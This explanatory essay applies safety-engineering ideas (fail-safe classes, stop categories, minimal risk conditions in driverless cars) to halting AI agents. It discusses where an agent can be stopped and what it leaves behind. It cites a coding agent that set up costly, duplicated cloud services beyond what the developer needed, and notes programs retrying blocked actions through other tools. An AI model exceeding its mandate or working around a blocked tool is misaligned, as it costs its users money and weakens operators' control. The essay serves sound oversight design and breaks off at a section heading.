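# Fail-safe and fail-operational design for AI agents, and what a minimal risk condition for them would be

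## Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational: what the terms mean

Fail-safe and fail-operational are terms from safety engineering for what a machine does when part of it breaks. A fail-safe machine stops doing its job and moves to a condition in which it poses little danger. A fail-operational machine keeps doing its job at full capability, and a fail-degraded one keeps doing it at reduced capability. The choice between them depends largely on what happens when the machine stops working. Losing power is safe for a robot vacuum cleaner, which stays where it is and at worst leaves the floor half clean, but losing power to the steering and brakes is dangerous for a car at motorway speed, which keeps moving with nobody in control of it.

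An AI agent is a language model together with the program that runs it and the tools, accounts and services through which it acts. The model alone only produces text. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt dangerous machines, gives the example of an email. The model produces a request to send it, but nothing goes out until the program that holds the account executes the request. Whoever controls the program can therefore block the agent's actions by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model goes on producing.

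Being able to stop an agent does not make stopping it safe, though. An agent that summarises news articles is like the vacuum cleaner. An agent halfway through moving a company's customer records from one database to another may be more like the car, because a stop at the wrong moment leaves some records in both places and some in neither. Perez observes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state", which presupposes that a clean stop is possible. Perez complains that such requirements are rarely detailed enough to settle what a safe state is.

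### Four criteria and five classes

Engineers have no settled definitions for these terms. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found some twenty publications on automated vehicles that used the terms without defining them. Published definitions also conflict. Some call a system fail-operational if it keeps working just long enough to reach a safe stop, others only if it continues normal operation. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz requires only a minimal level of service after a failure, while the control engineer Mogens Blanke and colleagues require unchanged performance. Definitions of "fail-safe" vary too. NASA's definition allows a system to go on controlling the operation after the failure, and the risk researchers Möller and Hansson reserve the word for a system "designed not to fail". In aircraft certification,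 a fail-safe design is one in which a failure does not prevent continued safe flight and landing, which is nearly the opposite of switching off. Two people who agree that AI agents should be "fail-safe" may therefore want different things.

Stolte and colleagues wrote their taxonomy to end this confusion in the car industry. They expect the definitions to work in other domains too but do not discuss AI agents, so applying the definitions to agents extends their work.

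They start from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. The standard defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a system or part of it to fail. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, which implies a threshold below which people accept the risk and above which the system counts as unsafe. A safe state is then a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 itself defines a safe state more narrowly, as an operating mode that a system has in case of a failure. CCAM Taxonomy's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary for automated transport, still gives the narrower wording as the current consensus. The broader definition is more useful here because it includes a healthy car driving normally, so a system doesn't have to be stationary to be in a safe state.

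The definition of harm in ISO 26262 is too narrow for AI agents, because it covers physical injury and damage to people's health but excludes damage to property or reputation. Under that definition, almost every state of an agent that handles invoices would count as safe, including one in which it has paid the same supplier forty times. Anyone who adapts the definition for agents has to widen "harm" to cover lost money, destroyed data and interrupted services, and specify how much of each is unreasonable.

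To classify a system, Stolte and colleagues settle four points in order: whether a fault is present, whether the system can keep a safe state despite it, whether the system still provides its specified function, and how well it does so. They fold the safe state and the function into a single quantity, the operability o(f), where f stands for the faults present:

- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state while providing its specified function;
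- o(f) = 0 if the system is in a safe state while not providing it;
- o(f) = −1 otherwise.

The remaining criterion compares the system's available performance, pₐ(f), with its nominal performance, pₙₒₘ. Available performance is what the system can still deliver with the faults f, and nominal performance is what engineers expect from it when it has no faults. Five classes follow.

| Class | Faults | o(f) | Performance | Example |
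|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | none | 1 | pₐ ≥ pₙₒₘ | a healthy car on the road |
| Fail-operational | one or more | 1 | pₐ(f) ≥ pₙₒₘ | a spare motor fully covers for a dead one |
| Fail-degraded | one or more | 1 | pₐ(f) < pₙₒₘ | an engine's "limp home" mode, which continues the trip at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | one or more | 0 | no function to measure | a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery |
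| Fail-unsafe | one or more | −1 | irrelevant | a car at speed with no steering |

The letter f stands for a combination of faults, possibly several at once, and a system's class applies only for that combination. A system with ten distinct possible faults has 1,024 combinations of them, counting the case of no fault; with thirty faults there are more than a billion. Car engineers usually keep this manageable by assuming that only one fault occurs at a time. Even then, a single fault that the designers did not cover invalidates a label given to the whole system. A claim that an agent is fail-safe is therefore incomplete unless it names the faults, as in "this agent is fail-safe when it loses its network connection", which somebody can test. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies the same restriction to nuclear equipment, where a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure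 and situation.

Stolte and colleagues admit that their scheme is mainly theoretical and that nobody had yet validated it in series production. They also doubt whether engineers can really divide the faults of a complex system into a list of separate items. This doubt is more serious for AI agents than for cars. An expired password or a crashed server can be listed as a separate fault, but when a model misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong folder, the program, the tools and the network are all working. Stolte and colleagues assume that designers have specified the system adequately and allowed for its technical limitations, and they leave failures of this sort to later work. One can still call a misread instruction a fault, since it is an abnormal condition that can make the agent fail, but then neither the list of faults nor the list of their combinations has an obvious end.

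### A motor that stops inside a steering system that does not

A component and the system it belongs to often fall into different classes. Stolte and colleagues show this with a steer-by-wire car, in which electronics alone set the angle of the wheels. A control unit calculates how much torque the steering needs and divides it between two motors, A and B, which push the same steering rack. If a fault occurs in motor A and a protective mechanism forces it into a torque-free state, motor A can no longer steer, but it does not resist motor B either. Taken alone, motor A is fail-safe for this fault, with o(f) = 0, because it stops performing its function and enters a defined harmless condition.

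The steering system's class depends on motor B. Suppose, for illustration, that the car needs 100 units of torque. If B can supply all 100 alone, the system keeps its nominal performance and is fail-operational, so driving can continue as before. If B can supply only 60, the system is fail-degraded, provided that 60 units are enough to steer the car safely. If they are not enough, the steering is fail-unsafe, even though motor A failed as designed. The steering is also fail-unsafe if a fault makes both motors torque-free at speed, unless the car has another way to steer or stop. A car with two fail-safe motors is therefore not necessarily fail-safe. The example also assumes that the control unit is itself fail-operational, because two working motors would receive no commands if it failed.

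Conversely, a system can fail more safely than its main component. In a second example, the software that normally drives an automated car develops a fault that leaves it unable to keep the car safe, so its operability is −1. A separate emergency system, Safe Halt, then takes over. It follows a path that the normal software had already planned for such a case and sets the speed using its own obstacle detection. The path ends in a minimal risk condition, the stable condition that a driverless vehicle brings itself to when it cannot continue its trip. The car as a whole is therefore fail-safe, with o(f) = 0, although its main component is fail-unsafe. This works only if the planned stopping place really is a safe state, which Stolte and colleagues assume but do not prove, and if the component that switches from the normal software to Safe Halt is fail-operational.

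AI agents are nested in the same way. The language model is one component, the program around it is another, and the agent may be part of a larger operation, such as a hospital's appointment system. If a fault stops the model from producing output, the program's response can fall in one class and the hospital's in another.

Kopetz also points out that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer that controls it, and Stolte and colleagues take up this point in their survey. When a railway signalling computer fails, the railway can stop its trains by setting every signal to red, and stationary trains are safe. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state if its flight control computer fails. For an agent, the controlled object is whatever its tools can reach, such as a code repository, a bank account or a pumping station. An operator who knows that the model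 has stopped may still not know whether the pumping station is safe.

### Stopping comes in kinds

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine, called stop categories. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it keeps power until it has come to a controlled stop, then loses it. In category 2, it also comes to a controlled stop, but the power stays on afterwards. According to a summary by the equipment maker Schneider Electric, which category a machine needs depends on its risk assessment and on what it has to do.

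A robot arm shows the difference. In a category 0 stop, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, every joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path until it stands still. The company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the fault lies in the safety-related parts of the control system, presumably because a controlled stop needs a controller that still works. The same trade-off applies to an AI agent. Revoking all its passwords at once resembles category 0, while telling it to finish the current step, close its files and report where it got to resembles category 1. The controlled stop is an option only while somebody has grounds to trust the agent, or some other program, to carry it out.

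Even an escalator has two ways of stopping. Perez describes the "glide stop" on Washington's metro escalators, which slows the steps to a halt within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) so that riders keep their balance. The emergency button stops the steps immediately, which can injure people, and this is one reason the transit authority at first preferred not to advertise the button.

In a chemical plant, the main problem is how to stop. A running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and simply cutting the power can cause the runaway reaction or toxic gas release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order, under written procedures. American law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", and even when a court halts work because of an imminent danger, the order must allow for the people needed to stop "in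 a safe and orderly manner".

Perez lists several protective layers behind the operators: an automatic shutdown system, then relief valves, then physical containment. The automatic system consists of sensors, control logic and valves, and it drives the plant to a defined safe state once a measurement crosses a threshold. In a common arrangement, losing power or signal has the same effect, so the plant can survive a power failure that would be dangerous without such valves. The plant had no safe state it could reach unaided, so engineers built one and the means of reaching it. This gives some reason to hope that a safe state can be built for an AI agent that has none at present.

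The shutdown layer can also fail, or an attacker can compromise it. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. According to Perez, it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### Automatic landing: two classes for two kinds of weather

Aviation regulators have gone furthest in tying the class of a system to the conditions of its use. Airliners can land under automatic control in thick fog, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) recognises two classes of equipment for this. If a fail-passive landing system fails, the failure causes no significant change in the aircraft's path or attitude. The system may lose the ability to land the aircraft, in which case the pilots normally break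 off the approach and climb away. A fail-operational landing system can complete the approach and touchdown after any single component fails. The agency's newer equipment rules, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems* (2026), still refer to the 2018 document for permission to fly approaches in thick fog.

In the terms of Stolte and colleagues, the fail-passive system is close to fail-safe. It stops performing its function without causing trouble, and the pilots and the rest of the aircraft keep flying. The pilots need visual cues for this to work. With a fail-passive system, they typically use a decision height of at least 50 feet, by which point they must see enough of the runway to judge that the aircraft will touch down in the right place. The FAA therefore allows such landings only when visibility along the touchdown area is at least 600 feet (175 metres), the minimum that gives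 a pilot the necessary cues at that height.

The limit falls to 300 feet (75 metres) when the systems for both the landing and the roll along the runway afterwards are fail-operational. The pilots do not need to see the runway to touch down, but the FAA keeps the 300-foot limit because somebody still has to steer the aircraft off the runway. If the landing system is fail-operational but the roll system is only fail-passive, the limit at touchdown is 400 feet, since a pilot may have to take over the steering on the ground.

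The right response to a failure also changes during the approach. Fail-operational landings have an "alert height", which the airline sets at 200 feet or lower with the FAA's approval. If a redundant part fails above that height, the crew must abandon the approach, even though the system could probably still land. If the same part fails below it, the crew may continue, and the system must be able to finish the landing despite the failure.

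Equipment can also lose its class after a failure. *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General*, a rule of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), requires a fail-operational landing system to behave as a fail-passive one after a first failure that removes its fail-operational capability. The system then has no backup, so the next fault will end the automatic landing. The regulators accept this because a second failure in the last seconds before touchdown is very unlikely. EASA requires the probability of losing the whole system below the alert height to be "extremely remote". The same assumption would be much harder to defend for an agent that runs for weeks after its first fault.

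## The minimal risk condition in driverless cars, and how it has worked

When an airliner's automatic landing system fails, the pilots take over, but a driverless taxi has no driver who can. It cannot switch itself off at speed, so it has to keep driving at least until it can stop somewhere reasonable. That stop is its minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International that much of the industry uses to describe how much of the driving a car does itself. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5).

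### Who has to stop the car

J3016 separates driving a car, which it calls the "dynamic driving task", from choosing its destination and route. *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems* (Ackermann, 2023), a doctoral thesis on emergency stopping, quotes the main definitions in full. The dynamic driving task consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it to handle, such as certain roads, times of day and kinds of weather.

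Normal driving can end because something the driving task depends on fails, or because the car is about to leave its design domain, for instance when snow starts to fall on a car designed only for dry roads. J3016 calls the response to either the fallback. A person who takes the wheel can drive on or stop, but an automated system can complete the fallback only by reaching a minimal risk condition. J3016 defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

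At Levels 1 and 2 of driving automation, a person drives with the system's help. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system also handles the fallback within its design domain, and at Level 5 it does so without that restriction. The passengers of a Level 4 car may be asleep, or the car may be empty, so nobody may be able to take over in time. The system therefore has to reach the minimal risk condition itself.

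These roles describe what the driver or the system is expected to do, whether or not they do it. SAE explains that a driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control is still the driver. By the same reasoning, a Level 4 car that fails to reach a minimal risk condition is still a Level 4 car, but it has not done what Level 4 requires. J3016 also provides for a last resort, the "failure mitigation strategy". If a catastrophic failure disables the driving system, or if the occupant of a Level 3 car keeps ignoring a request to take over, other parts of the vehicle bring it to a controlled stop along its current path.

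### Ways of stopping

J3016 does not specify how or where the car should stop. An international standard, ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), partly fills this gap. It covers the minimal risk manoeuvre, the actions that take the car from normal driving to the minimal risk condition. The standard applies to light vehicles with Level 3 to 5 systems and classifies manoeuvres mainly by where the car stops.

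In the simplest type, type 1, called a straight stop, the car brakes while heading straight. In an in-lane stop, type 2, it also steers to stay within its lane. A road shoulder stop takes the car out of traffic, which is usually better for everyone but requires sensors that can tell whether the way across is clear. The car can switch types during the manoeuvre. This first part of the standard sets detailed requirements and tests only for the straight stop and the in-lane stop.

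ISO calls for a minimal risk manoeuvre to stop the car in the safest achievable way, which may not be as quick as emergency braking. A separate function continues to avoid collisions during the manoeuvre. The manoeuvre may break traffic rules, for example by ending in a traffic lane. Once it has begun, the system cannot return to normal driving automatically. A car that pauses because conditions have changed is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre if it remains within its design domain and can still drive.

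Under draft EU rules from July 2022, which Ackermann summarises, the car should aim to decelerate by no more than 4 metres per second squared unless the failure is severe. At that rate, a car travelling at 130 km/h needs about nine seconds and more than 160 metres to stop, and something has to steer it throughout. The rules allow the car to drive on only after a self-check or a human operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

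The best place to stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), another entry in the EU-funded glossary for automated transport, gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle might halt at once if its forward lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, is damaged.

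Andreas Reschka and Markus Maurer argued in 2015, according to Ackermann, that a car on a fast road should stop outside the flow of traffic, where others can see it from far enough away and where it does not block emergency vehicles. T. Leonhardt added in 2018 that the drive to the stopping place is itself risky. A longer drive to a better place may therefore not be worth it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping in the lane carries a risk of 1 during the manoeuvre and 9 while the car stands there, and that stopping on the shoulder carries risks of 3 and 2. The shoulder is better, with a total of 5 against 10. If a fault has disabled the sensors on that side, crossing to the shoulder might carry a risk of 12 instead of 3. That would raise the shoulder's total to 14, and the car should stop in its lane. In practice, nobody can estimate these risks with much confidence. Ackermann found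 no common definitions or metrics for evaluating minimal risk conditions, and concluded that a developer could not yet derive detailed requirements for a stopping place from the existing work.

### Safe Halt: planning the stop before the fault

A car that has lost its main sensors has to find a good stopping place when it is least able to. Some research designs brake to a standstill using the last available data and assume the worst about what other road users will do. This works for a short stop, but the risk grows the longer the car drives on old data. Safe Halt, the emergency system used as an example earlier, instead relies on a route planned while the sensors still worked. It comes from UNICARagil, a German research project that built four driverless prototypes for city traffic.

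During normal driving, the main software plans two routes, one for the trip and one from the car's present position to a minimal risk condition. It keeps sending the emergency route to Safe Halt, which stores the latest version. The stored route gives the car's position, heading and maximum speed at each point, but no times. A separate monitor checks the main system's remaining capabilities. When they are no longer sufficient, Safe Halt takes over and follows the stored route exactly. It uses its own radar and ultrasonic sensors only to look for obstacles on that route. It can slow down or stop for an obstacle, but it cannot steer around it or exceed the stored speed.

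The speed limits on the stored route make the car brake quickly at first, which removes most of its kinetic energy. The car then creeps to the stopping place and halts gently. The creeping speed is a compromise, because a slower car does less damage but is a more surprising obstacle to the traffic behind it. In one of Ackermann's tests, the car stopped for an object in its path, then drove on to the planned stopping place once the object was gone.

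Safe Halt does not check whether the road along the stored route is passable, so the main planner has to guarantee that it is. It also needs working brakes, steering and motion control, and it cannot cope with a failure of the car's electrical supply. Because it sits idle until the car needs it, the car has to keep checking that it would work. If Safe Halt fails, the main system has to carry out the minimal risk manoeuvre instead.

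Letting the main software plan its own fallback route has another weakness. If a fault corrupts the planning before the monitor detects it, Safe Halt may store a bad route and then follow it. An AI agent that wrote its own shutdown plan would have the same problem.

Ackermann nevertheless concluded that Safe Halt makes a driverless car fail-safe for a large share of its possible fault combinations. The prototypes were limited to daylight without rain, snow or fog, and Ackermann recommended validating the design in public traffic.

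### Whether a minimal risk condition is a safe state

Standards differ on whether a minimal risk condition is a safe state, meaning one without unreasonable risk. Stolte and colleagues compared two documents. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when no part of the car is broken, equates the two terms. ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving safety, distinguishes them. It defines a safe state as an operating mode that is "reasonably safe" and a minimal risk condition as the condition a car may reach after its manoeuvre in order to reduce the risk of a crash. In that condition, the remaining risk may still be higher than people will accept.

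The technical report's distinction between the two terms seems right, because "minimal" means the lowest risk among the available options, while "safe" means a risk within a set limit. In the invented example, the best option for the car with blinded sensors was to stop in its lane, at a total risk of 10. If people accept a risk of no more than 6, the car has reached its minimal risk condition but is still unsafe.

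Laws have the same gap. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires a driverless car to stop at the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights. The draft EU rules use similar wording. Ackermann points out that the safest possible place may not be safe, and that the laws therefore require less than what engineers mean by safety.

Treating the two terms as the same would be harmless if designers had shown in advance that every minimal risk condition in a car's design domain is safe. Stolte and colleagues only assume such a proof for Safe Halt, and producing one would be hard because the risk depends partly on how well other road users adapt to a stopped car.

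### What the system can manage and what it should manage

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith sees another problem in the J3016 definition. It lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type and extent of the system's failure, so a worse failure permits a worse stop. In an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, he proposes splitting the concept in two. The attainable minimal risk condition is the best one the car can reach given everything that is wrong, including faults in the driving system. The expected minimal risk condition is the one it should reach given the state of the road and the rest of the vehicle, assuming the driving system works.

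Three cases show the difference between the condition a car can attain and the one expected of it. If a car's driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, it may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, however good the driving system is. Stopping in the lane, switching on the hazard lights and calling for help is then both the attainable and the expected condition. The same is true if a blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable. If the car hits a deer and loses critical sensors, it may also be unable to do better than stop in its lane, because it cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. But the road and the rest of the vehicle would still have allowed it to reach the shoulder, so the shoulder is the expected condition and the driving system has failed.

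Smith does not think every such failure deserves blame, since engineers always have to allow for imperfection. A human driver blinded by the collision might also stop in the lane. But engineers can give a car spare sensors, which they can't do for a human driver.

Without this distinction, Smith argues, the definition of Level 4 becomes circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop the system can manage, any system that can stop always reaches it. A car that asks its occupant to take over, gets no response and halts in its lane has long been the standard example of Level 3, but under the circular definition it would count as Level 4. Level 3 would disappear, and a manufacturer could reach Level 4 with a car whose only fallback is to brake.

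Smith's remedy is a minimum standard under which the expected condition is a stop outside any active traffic lane, unless the road or a part of the vehicle other than the driving system prevents it. The person has to achieve this at Level 3, and the system has to at Level 4. A poor design does not lower the standard. If a driving system loses its main power supply and has no adequate backup, the car has failed to reach the expected condition.

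By this standard, some stops that others accept would count as failures. FAME gives the immediate halt of a shuttle with a damaged lidar as an example of a minimal risk condition. The lidar is part of the driving system, so Smith would compare this stop with where the shuttle would have stopped if its lidar had been working. If it would have reached a lay-by 50 metres further on, the shuttle has failed. Safe Halt is meant to prevent such failures with a stored route and independent sensors, which could still take a car to the shoulder after it hits a deer.

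The proposal requires a boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and Smith admits that drawing it is tricky. A brake actuator might belong to either, especially in a vehicle designed from the start to drive itself. SAE also acknowledges that the two may share hardware and software. Smith replies that J3016 already relies on this boundary, for example when it assigns the failure mitigation strategy to the vehicle rather than the driving system.

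### When the manoeuvre does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

According to Cruise, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and therefore tried to move the car out of traffic. The car should have stayed where it was. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon halted its driverless service across the United States. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

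The roadside is normally a safer place to stop than a traffic lane. In this case, all the danger came from driving there, and the software assessed that danger incorrectly because it had assessed the crash incorrectly. J3016 does not address this case well, since it defines the minimal risk condition by the risk of a crash, and the crash had already happened. FAME's explanation uses the broader phrase "a collision or other loss", which would cover a person trapped under the car. Even with the broader definition, a car that has just hit something needs to determine what it hit, and where that person or object is now, before it moves again.

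### When the stopped car is in the way

A car stopped in front of a fire station may be unlikely to crash, but it can still do serious harm by blocking a fire engine. California has begun to regulate stopped cars as a problem in their own right. In draft rules, the California DMV (2025), the state's vehicle agency, asked companies applying for a permit to report any "vehicle immobilization" in the previous 12 months.

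The state's newer rules also give emergency services more control. Companies have to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, Sierra Daily News reports. Local officials can declare an area off limits and, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, require a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

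A car that has reached a minimal risk condition may be unable to comply. Under ISO 23793-1, its driving system cannot automatically go back to normal once the manoeuvre has begun, and the draft EU rules require confirmation that the fault is gone. These are sensible precautions against a faulty car setting off again, but they mean somebody may have to restart the car, control it remotely or tow it, and two minutes is little time for any of these.

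A stopped car also needs energy to move again. In July 2026, driverless cars were stranded with flat batteries in the Presidio, a park in San Francisco. A remote operator can do little with such a car, so it stays there until somebody arrives to charge or remove it.

### When a whole fleet stops together

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

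Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that a car sometimes sends a request to the company's staff to confirm what it should do. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late. The company also pointed out that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day, so most of them had handled the outage.

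The waiting cars blocked the drivers behind them, whether or not the cars had a fault. They may not have begun a minimal risk manoeuvre by ISO's definition, which excludes a temporary stop within the design domain.

The trouble came from the cars sharing one pool of staff. If 20 staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, they can handle 40 requests a minute. That is plenty when requests arrive at random, but if 400 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits ten minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. A safety analysis that looks at one car at a time will miss it, because each stop may be acceptable alone even when hundreds of them together block the routes that ambulances need.

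Waymo responded by revising its emergency procedures and giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but the cars still share other dependencies, such as the mobile network and their software.

### When the car should have stopped and did not

California's freeway ban of November 2026 followed incidents in which Waymo's driverless cars kept driving. On 5 November, three of them entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the state's vehicle agency ordered Waymo off the freeways, saying that its driverless operations there posed "an imminent hazard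 to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

Waymo had already paused freeway trips in May because of construction zones, and Potter writes that the company's June recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones.

ISO 23793-1 covers the minimal risk manoeuvre from its beginning to the final stop, but not how the system detects a failure or decides to begin. ISO explains that there are many possible triggers and that the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. Germany's act requires a driverless car to recognise the limits of its system, but a car whose software classifies a closed lane as open will not recognise that it has reached a limit, no matter how well it can stop.

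Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also claims that its cars have 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. But that figure covers all its driverless driving, so it is weak evidence about the danger to road workers in a closed lane. On 20 November the company recalled its cars for a software update. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the recall covers closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand.

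Waymo also took its cars off freeways in its other markets, where California's order did not apply, and kept running on ordinary streets. In Stolte and colleagues' terms, the service as a whole was fail-degraded, because Waymo stopped the part it could not yet make safe and continued the rest. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The state has set no date for a decision.

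## What stopping does to a running AI agent

A stopped AI agent is harder to assess than a stopped driverless taxi, which anyone can see in the road, because the agent works through databases, mail servers and payment services that often belong to other companies. Some of these systems keep carrying out the agent's instructions after it has stopped.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez lists six places where somebody can halt an agent, but does not claim that the list is complete. An agent can be halted in several places because its parts usually sit on different machines. The model runs on one firm's servers, the program that calls it on another's, and the tools may belong to several other firms.

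| Place | What stops | What carries on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | new output, and so new instructions | instructions already issued | the model's provider |
| The interfaces to tools and services | the agent's use of one tool | the program, which may retry or use another tool | the company that deploys the agent |
| The program's server | the program | the model, which still serves other customers, and jobs already sent to other services | the deploying company or its cloud operator |
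| The model's servers | the model's answers to requests | the program, with its tool calls already issued | the model's provider |
| The processors | whatever runs on them | instructions already sent elsewhere | the chip maker or a regulator |
| The power supply | the equipment it feeds | everything the agent has set going elsewhere | the electricity company or the data centre |

Halting a model can affect many agents at once. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Any agent running on either model would have lost access to it, even mid-task. Anyone who runs an agent on a rented model therefore has to plan for a halt ordered by people who don't know the agent exists.

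Cutting off a tool is more selective, since an operator can remove the payment service and leave the search engine. But the program may keep trying to complete the blocked action, though not necessarily to evade the operator. Programs routinely retry failed requests, and a model that can't send a message by email may try a web form instead. Shutting down the program's server ends these attempts, unless somebody restarts the program on another machine.

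A stop built into the processors is still only a proposal. Researchers have suggested chips that run only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their licence, and otherwise stop by default. Valves in a chemical plant similarly move to a safe position when they lose power, but engineers have checked that position in advance. Nobody has checked what every agent on a chip would leave behind if the chip's licence lapsed. Cutting the power may also destroy the logs of what the agent did, while leaving its effects on other systems in place.

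A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers may control most of these places itself. More often, no single party does, and a full halt needs several firms to cooperate. Perez compares this with the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Containing it took antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that register domain names, and one participant later recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

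### Unfinished and finished actions

An unfinished action is an instruction that the agent issued before it stopped but that has not yet been carried out. It might be a payment in a bank's queue, an email scheduled for the evening or a task handed to another agent. Halting the agent does not cancel the instruction, so somebody with access to the service that holds it has to cancel it there. An operator who starts by revoking all the agent's passwords may remove the only way to cancel the payment.

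Halting an agent at any of the six places does not undo the actions it has finished, such as messages sent, orders placed and records changed. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells off its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Stopping it prevents further sales, but reversing the completed ones is slow and costly, and may only partly succeed.

Some actions also go on doing harm after the agent has finished its work and there is nothing left to halt. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month and duplicated services the developer already had. The developer found out six months later, long after the agent had finished, from a bill for $2,400 for a setup that should have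 cost about $30.

Designers can give a halt more time to work by delaying the point at which an action becomes final. Perez proposes that the law require a delay between certain instructions and their irreversible effects. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable, and a mail system could hold messages before sending them. Because such delays also slow down every legitimate transfer and message, Perez would limit them to actions whose potential harm justifies them, with exceptions where the delay itself would be dangerous.

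### Illustration: a halt after 6,000 of 10,000 records

The following example is invented. A company uses an agent to move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one.

1. At noon the agent schedules a job with the database service to delete the old database at midnight. The move should be finished by then.
2. The agent moves the records in batches of 500. It copies a whole batch to the new database and then deletes the originals.
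3. By two o'clock it has moved 12 batches, or 6,000 records. It has also copied 300 records of the next batch but not yet deleted their originals.
4. An operator notices something wrong and halts the agent.
5. At midnight the database service runs the deletion job, unless somebody has cancelled it.

The operator could stop the agent immediately, let it finish the current batch, or let it finish the batch and then cancel its queued jobs and save a checkpoint recording how far it got.

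| | Immediate cut | Stop after the batch | Stop with cancellation and checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in the new database | 6,300 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Records in the old database | 4,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Records in both | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion at midnight | runs | runs | cancelled |
| Records lost | 3,700 | 3,500 | 0 |

Finishing the batch removes the duplicates but does little about the main danger, the deletion job, which was harmless while the agent kept working but became destructive when it halted. If "harm" includes lost data, the customer database is fail-unsafe in Stolte and colleagues' terms after either of the first two stops, even though the agent stopped exactly as the operator asked.

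The slower stops are not always better, though. If the operator halted the agent because it was garbling addresses as it copied them, letting it finish the batch would add 200 more garbled records and delete 500 good originals. The operator should instead cut the agent off immediately and cancel the midnight job directly with the database service. This works only if the operator knows that the job exists, so somebody has to keep a list of queued jobs outside the agent. Better still, the deletion job could check that the old database is empty before deleting it, so that no records would be lost however the agent stopped.

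Even the most careful of these stops leaves 6,500 customers in one database and 3,500 in the other. Staff who check only one will conclude that some customers do not exist.

### How often anybody stops a harmful AI system

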